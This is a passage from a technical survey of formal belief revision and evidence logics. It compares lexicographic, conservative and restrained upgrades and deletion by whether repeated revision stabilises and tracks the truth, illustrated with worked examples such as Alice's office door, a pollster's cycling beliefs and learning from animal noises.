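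Two recent papers extend the approach. Sedlár observes that all earlier versions assume classical logic, under which an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. He shows that the definition of justification carries over unchanged to intuitionistic logic. In relevant logic, where a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence, the definition needs one more operator, for the worlds where some true evidence rules φ out. He gives complete axioms for both. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) adds an operator for sharing evidence within a group and axiomatises two of the resulting logics. Sharing evidence can support conclusions that a group wouldn't reach by comparing beliefs. If Alice has the report "both or neither" and her colleague has "lights off", neither believes that the door is locked, but their pooled evidence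 supports it.

### Evidence that ranks worlds

A set of worlds can only include or exclude each world, and the models above treat all pieces of evidence as equally reliable. *Evidence Logics with Relational Evidence* (Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman, 2017) represents each piece as an order on the worlds. Another order ranks the pieces by reliability, and a rule merges them all into one plausibility order.

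In one example, a patient consults an intern, a family doctor and an allergist. Each doctor ranks asthma, allergy, cold and flu by how well they explain the symptoms. If the patient trusts all three equally, she doesn't come to believe that she has an allergy, but she does come to believe it if she puts the allergist first, then the family doctor, then the intern.

The merging rule in this example is lexicographic. World w is at least as plausible as v if, for every piece of evidence, either that piece ranks w at least as high as v, or some more reliable piece ranks w strictly higher. If all the pieces are equally reliable, w must rank at least as high as v on every piece. If each piece also only divides the worlds into those that fit and those that don't, this is the order that van Benthem and Pacuit derive.

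Ranking the messages by reliability resolves Alice's conflict. If she trusts the guard most, then the passer-by, then the colleague, her order is w2, w4, w1, w3, and she believes that the door is unlocked and the lights are off. Adding a new message as the most reliable piece of evidence is a lexicographic upgrade. If no two existing pieces are equally reliable, adding it as the least reliable one only breaks ties between worlds, as in Papini's rule. Choosing between these rules therefore means judging how reliable the new message is compared with the others.

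A weakness of the lexicographic rule is that less reliable sources cannot outvote a more reliable one, however many there are. Majority voting would let them, but Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman exclude it because it can produce cycles, in which w ranks above v, v above u and u above w. The Borda rule, which scores worlds by their position in each ranking, meets their requirements but ignores reliability.

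### Prioritised belief bases

One can also store the evidence as a belief base, a set of sentences that the agent holds explicitly, without all their consequences. *Bringing Belief Base Change into Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Souza and Moreira, 2019) uses priority graphs, a format due to Fenrong Liu, in which a finite set of factual sentences has a strict, possibly partial, order of priority. The graph orders worlds by the same lexicographic rule: w ≤ v if, for every sentence in the graph that is true in v but false in w, some sentence of higher priority is true in w but false in v.

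Alice's original order comes from the graph with "lights off" first and "locked or lights on" second. (Plain "locked" in second place would break the tie between w3 and w4.) The upgrades become edits to this list:

- For a lexicographic upgrade, put "unlocked" at the top. The list "unlocked", "lights off", "locked or lights on" gives w2, w4, w1, w3.
- For a conservative upgrade, put "unlocked and lights off" at the top, since w2 is the best unlocked-door world. This gives w2, then w1, then w3 and w4 tied.

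The first edit is the same whatever else is on the list. The second requires working out which of the worlds where the door is unlocked are best, and that depends on the whole list.

Not every plausibility model comes from such a graph, because no factual sentence separates two worlds that agree on all the basic facts, even if one is more plausible. Souza and Moreira therefore allow only one world for each combination of facts, and they prove that a graph then exists for every model. For each group of tied worlds, they use a sentence that is true in exactly those worlds and give it the group's priority.

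The graph still doesn't determine a single model, because it also induces every smaller model obtained by deleting worlds. Souza and others had found earlier that conditions on graph edits could express some of the postulates for repeated revision but not others. Souza and Moreira use "grounded" graphs, which also record which worlds the agent considers possible, to express two of the postulates that the earlier conditions could not. They also characterise the edits that can represent an operation on plausibility models, a question earlier papers had left open.

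Some edits to a list of prioritized sentences cannot be computed from the order alone, because two lists with the same order can give different orders after the same edit. Removal in evidence models failed for the same reason. The list "locked and lights off", "lights off" induces the same order as Alice's list. Striking out every sentence that implies "lights off" leaves Alice with "locked or lights on", which puts w2 last, but it leaves the other list empty, so all four worlds tie. The original order here was total, so prioritized sentences contain distinctions that even the sets of an evidence model do not.

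## Does repeated revision settle down, and does it reach the truth?

The comparisons so far have covered two or three messages. Another way to judge a rule is to ask whether the agent's beliefs stop changing over a long series of messages, and whether they are then true.

In *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, Baltag and Smets (2011) study repeated revision for one agent and finitely many worlds. They call an upgrade truthful if the evidence is true in the actual world when it arrives. A model has stabilised when no later upgrade in the series changes it.

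Repeating a factual message φ has no effect after the first time. According to van Benthem and Smets, deletion changes nothing if φ is already true in every world, and conservative upgrade changes nothing if the agent already believes φ. Lexicographic upgrade changes nothing if every φ-world is already ahead of every non-φ-world. When φ is factual, applying an operation once makes its condition true. But the order of the worlds can keep changing if the evidence is about the agent's beliefs, or if different messages alternate.

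### Cycles made of true messages

In Baltag and Smets's example, a pollster named Charles is thinking about how Mary will vote. He finds it most plausible that she will vote Democrat (d), then that she won't vote (n), then that she will vote Republican (r). In fact, she will vote Republican. An informant tells him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or your belief about whether she'll vote Democrat is wrong." Charles makes a conservative upgrade.

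1. He believes that Mary will vote Democrat, so the sentence is true in r and n but false in d. The best world where it is true is n, which moves to the front. The order is now n, d, r.
2. He now believes that she won't vote Democrat, so the sentence is true in r and d but false in n. World d moves to the front, and the order is d, n, r again.
3. The informant can repeat the same true sentence for ever, and Charles will alternate between two false beliefs.

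Any two successive messages are both true only in r, so Charles has enough information to work out Mary's vote. Restrained revision gives the same cycle, because the order has no ties to break.

Repeated lexicographic upgrade with the same sentence settles on the truth after two messages, but it can cycle if the sentence is about a conditional belief, as in "Either Mary will vote Republican, or, if you truthfully learned that she won't, your resulting belief about whether she'll vote Democrat would be wrong."

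| Messages so far | Conservative, sentence about belief | Lexicographic, sentence about belief | Lexicographic, sentence about conditional belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d, n, r | d, n, r | d, n, r |
| 1 | n, d, r | n, r, d | n, r, d |
| 2 | d, n, r | r, d, n | r, d, n |
| 3 | n, d, r | r, d, n | r, n, d |
| 4 | d, n, r | r, d, n | r, d, n |

In the last column, Charles correctly believes from the second message onwards that Mary will vote Republican, but his opinion about what she would do otherwise never settles.

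### What becomes stable

Baltag and Smets's results for finite models are as follows.

| Operation | Evidence | Beliefs | Conditional beliefs and the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | any sequence of truths | stabilise | stabilise |
| Lexicographic upgrade | true answers to one repeated question that doesn't mention conditional belief | stabilise | stabilise |
| Lexicographic upgrade | any other sequence of truths | stabilise | may cycle |
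| Lexicographic upgrade | some messages false | may cycle | may cycle |
| Conservative upgrade | truths, even one repeated sentence | may cycle | may cycle |

Conditional beliefs and the whole order share a column because conditional beliefs stabilise exactly when the order does. Repeated deletion always settles, since each deletion that has an effect leaves fewer worlds. If messages can be false, an agent who hears p, ¬p, p, ¬p and so on reverses its order every time, so the order never settles.

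True messages stabilise beliefs under lexicographic upgrade because the group of worlds at least as plausible as the actual one can shrink but never grow. Each message is true in the actual world, so the upgrade moves any world in the group where the message is false behind the actual one. A finite group can shrink only finitely often, and after that every message is true throughout it, so the order inside it stays fixed. The most plausible worlds are always in this group, so the agent's beliefs stay fixed too, although worlds behind the actual one may keep changing places for ever. Under conservative upgrade, the group shrinks only when the actual world is one of the most plausible worlds where the message is true, which never happens in Charles's case.

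The restriction to one repeated question matters. *Learning by Questions and Answers* claims that the whole order stabilises under any sequence of truthful lexicographic upgrades with sentences that don't mention conditional belief. Alice's office is a counterexample. Suppose the door is locked and the lights are off, and she hears "locked" and "lights off" alternately, forever. After each "locked" her order is w1, w3, w2, w4, and after each "lights off" it is w1, w2, w3, w4. Her belief conditional on having done exactly one of the two things therefore keeps switching between having forgotten the lights and having forgotten the door.

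Stable beliefs needn't be true, but Baltag and Smets show when they are. Under deletion or lexicographic upgrade with true answers to a series of questions, the agent reaches a stage after which it already believes every answer it is about to receive, since an answer it didn't believe would change the most plausible worlds. If the answers also settle every question that the language can express, the agent ends up believing all the truths and nothing else. The same happens if someone keeps telling it truths that it doesn't yet believe, because that process has to end. If someone only corrects its false beliefs, it ends up with true beliefs that may be incomplete. The lexicographic agent may never know that its beliefs have settled, since for all it knows the next message could change its mind.

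### Repeating one announcement

Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, studies repeated announcements of the same sentence φ. Each announcement removes the arrows to worlds where φ is false but keeps the worlds, so the analysis also covers false announcements that the agent believes. For one introspective agent, the part of the model that matters to the agent stops changing after finitely many announcements, even if there are infinitely many worlds. As with the unbelievable sentences discussed earlier, this is because each announcement that has an effect rules out at least one combination of truth values for the basic sentences in φ, and k basic sentences have at most 2^k combinations.

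Repetition can still leave the agent with inconsistent beliefs. Hearing "it is raining and you don't believe it" once makes the sentence false in every world that Alice considers possible, so if she accepts it a second time, she has no accessible worlds and believes everything. Yamada proves that if repeating a sentence always eventually makes it false, then some fixed number of announcements, the same for every model, leaves every agent believing everything. With two or more agents, the model may keep changing after any finite number of announcements. One of Yamada's sentences stays true after every finite number of them and becomes false only after infinitely many.

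### Learning which world is actual

Formal learning theory studies whether a learner who receives more and more data will eventually find the right answer. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) apply this question to revision rules. A learning problem consists of a set of worlds and a set of observations, each true in some of the worlds. Both sets may be infinite but must be countable, and no two worlds make exactly the same observations true.

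A stream of evidence is an infinite sequence of observations. For now, assume that it contains every observation that is true in the actual world and no others, in any order, and that some may appear only once. A rule identifies a world in the limit if, on every such stream for that world, the agent ranks it as the single most plausible world from some finite stage on. A problem is learnable if some method of any kind identifies all its worlds in the limit. A rule can learn a problem if it identifies all the problem's worlds from some starting plausibility order, and it is universal if it can learn every learnable problem.

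Suppose, for example, that Zoe's yard holds a hen, a dog or both, and that any animal there will eventually make a noise. Zoe can observe "there is a hen" and "there is a dog", but never that one is absent. Deletion leads her to the truth if she starts by ranking "only a hen" and "only a dog" as more plausible than "both". If she hears only clucking, she deletes "only a dog" and believes that there is only a hen. If she also hears a bark, she deletes "only a hen" too, which leaves "both".

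Some problems cannot be solved by any method. If the yard holds either a finite number of hens or infinitely many, and each observation has the form "there are at least n hens", no finite amount of evidence can justify settling on infinity. Baltag and colleagues adapt a theorem of Dana Angluin's that describes which problems are learnable. Each world w must have a finite "tell-tale" set of observations, all true in w, such that no other world makes them all true while making only some of w's true observations true. For "only a hen", the tell-tale is "there is a hen".

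Baltag and colleagues use these sets to build a starting order that ranks each world ahead of every other world that fits its tell-tale. Once the actual world's tell-tale has arrived, deletion has removed every world that doesn't fit it, so the actual world comes first. Deletion is therefore universal. Lexicographic upgrade is also universal, because after true factual messages it has the same most plausible worlds as deletion.

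Conservative upgrade isn't universal, and Zoe's yard shows why.

1. Suppose there is only a hen. Zoe hears only clucking, which is true in both "only a hen" and "both" and so never separates them. To identify the actual world, she must start with "only a hen" strictly ahead of "both".
2. By the same reasoning, "only a dog" must start strictly ahead of "both".
3. Now suppose that both animals are there. The best world with a hen is "only a hen" and the best with a dog is "only a dog". Each noise moves one of these to the front, and "both" stays last for ever.

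If clucks and barks alternate, Zoe alternates between two false beliefs, although every message is factual and true. Restrained revision fails in the same way, since it breaks ties but never moves "both" ahead of a world that was strictly more plausible. This happens because each message displaces the one before it, as when the red bird lost its colour.

### The starting order

A universal rule can still fail if the initial plausibility order is badly chosen. If Zoe starts by ranking "both" as most plausible and there is only a hen, she will believe in the dog forever under all four operations, because no true observation counts against it.

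Some learnable problems require a plausibility order that the definition used so far excludes. Suppose that the worlds are the natural numbers and each observation has the form "the number is at most k". An agent who favours larger numbers learns the answer. After "at most 40" it believes 40, and after "at most 12" it believes 12. But before any observation, this order has no most plausible world, because there is always a larger number. Suppose instead that the agent ranked 7 as most plausible and the actual number were 20. Every observation would also be true of 7, so the AGM postulate Inclusion would prevent the agent from ruling 7 out. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no AGM-style rule is universal if every set of worlds must have a most plausible member.

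The difficulty disappears if the agent can observe that things are absent as well as present. Deletion and lexicographic upgrade can then each solve every problem with countably many worlds, starting from any strict order that puts only finitely many worlds ahead of each world.

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, find that conservative upgrade also does better here. If it starts with all worlds equally plausible, it can solve any problem in which each world has a finite set of observations that are all true only there. The actual world always stays among the most plausible, and other worlds drop out of that group as evidence against them arrives. When there are finitely many worlds and the agent can observe both presence and absence, every problem meets this condition. The 2019 paper offers a four-world counterexample to this, but its agent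 cannot observe absences, so it does not contradict the 2025 theorem. For infinitely many worlds, Baccini and colleagues report that conservative upgrade still fails on some problems.

They also determine which starting orders let the conservative rule find the truth when there are finitely many worlds. Each world must be among the most plausible worlds where some observation is true, and for any world tied with it there, another such observation must be false at the tied world. Alice's usual order fails this test. Suppose her door is locked and the lights are on, and she hears "locked" once and then "lights on" for ever. The first message changes nothing, and the second leaves w3 and w4 tied as the most plausible worlds, so she never forms a view about the door. The only order that works for her four worlds is the one with all of them tied, which means she must start with no opinions about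 the door or the lights.

Deletion and lexicographic upgrade are less demanding, and exactly the same starting orders suit both of them.

### Errors that are later corrected

Baltag and colleagues then allow false observations, in problems where ¬p is observable whenever p is. They call a stream of observations fair if it contains every true observation, only finitely many errors, and a later correction of each error.

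Deletion fails because a single error permanently removes the actual world. Lexicographic upgrade remains universal because a later correction completely cancels an error. Suppose Alice hears ¬p, then some other factual messages, and then p. The message ¬p does not change the relative order of worlds that agree about p, and the final message determines the order of worlds that disagree about it, so her final order is the same as if she had never heard ¬p.

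Conservative upgrade can fail to reach the truth even with Alice's four worlds. Suppose all four start out tied, the door is locked and the lights are on. Alice hears "lights off" and "unlocked", both false, then "locked", and then "lights on" forever. The false reports put w1 and w2 ahead of w3 and w4, so "locked" moves only w1 to the front, and "lights on" then moves w3 and w4 to the front together. From then on she has no view about the door, even though "locked" corrected the earlier error. With any other starting order, conservative upgrade can fail even when all the evidence is true.

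Restrained revision can also fail to reach the truth. One message about the door and one about the lights permanently break all ties between worlds. If the actual world then ranks last, every true message is also true in a world ranked ahead of it, so the actual world never moves up.

| Rule | True evidence, any learnable problem | True evidence, finitely many worlds, absences observable | The same, with corrected errors |
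|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | yes | yes | no |
| Lexicographic upgrade | yes | yes | yes |
| Conservative upgrade | no | yes, with all worlds tied at first | no |
| Restrained revision | no | yes, with all worlds tied at first | no |

### What a test by outcome measures

This test separates rules that the postulates treat alike. Conservative, restrained and lexicographic revision all satisfy the AGM postulates and the Darwiche-Pearl conditions, but only lexicographic revision is universal. Deletion violates CR2 but still learns everything learnable when the evidence is true. The test is also stricter than the abilities Liberatore studies in *Iterated belief revision*, where he proves that conservative revision can turn the flat order into any other and can reverse a whole order. A learner cannot choose its evidence, so it must succeed on every stream that fits the actual world, not just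 on one helpful sequence of messages.

The assumptions make the learner's task easier. The learner considers the actual world possible from the start, every observable truth eventually turns up, and the starting order is chosen to suit the problem. Success also does not depend on how long the learner is wrong along the way. The wildlife park visitor who wrongly gives up a belief about the creature's colour does no worse by this standard if a later look restores it. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) studies less ideal learners with several kinds of cognitive bias and measures the effects in computer simulations.

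Fair streams also suit lexicographic upgrade especially well, because the rule always believes the latest message on each question and a correction follows every error. Suppose Alice has no opinion at first and hears "unlocked" five times, all false, then "locked" once, and from then on only "lights off", which is true. Lexicographic upgrade gives her the right answer about the door, but Shenoy's rule with equal weights adds up the messages and leaves her believing that it is unlocked. Other assumptions favour other rules. Suppose a faulty sensor reports on the door and the lights for ever and never stops making mistakes, but its true reports on each outnumber the false ones by an ever larger margin. Under Shenoy's rule, Alice eventually settles on the truth, but under lexicographic upgrade, she changes her mind every time the sensor is wrong.
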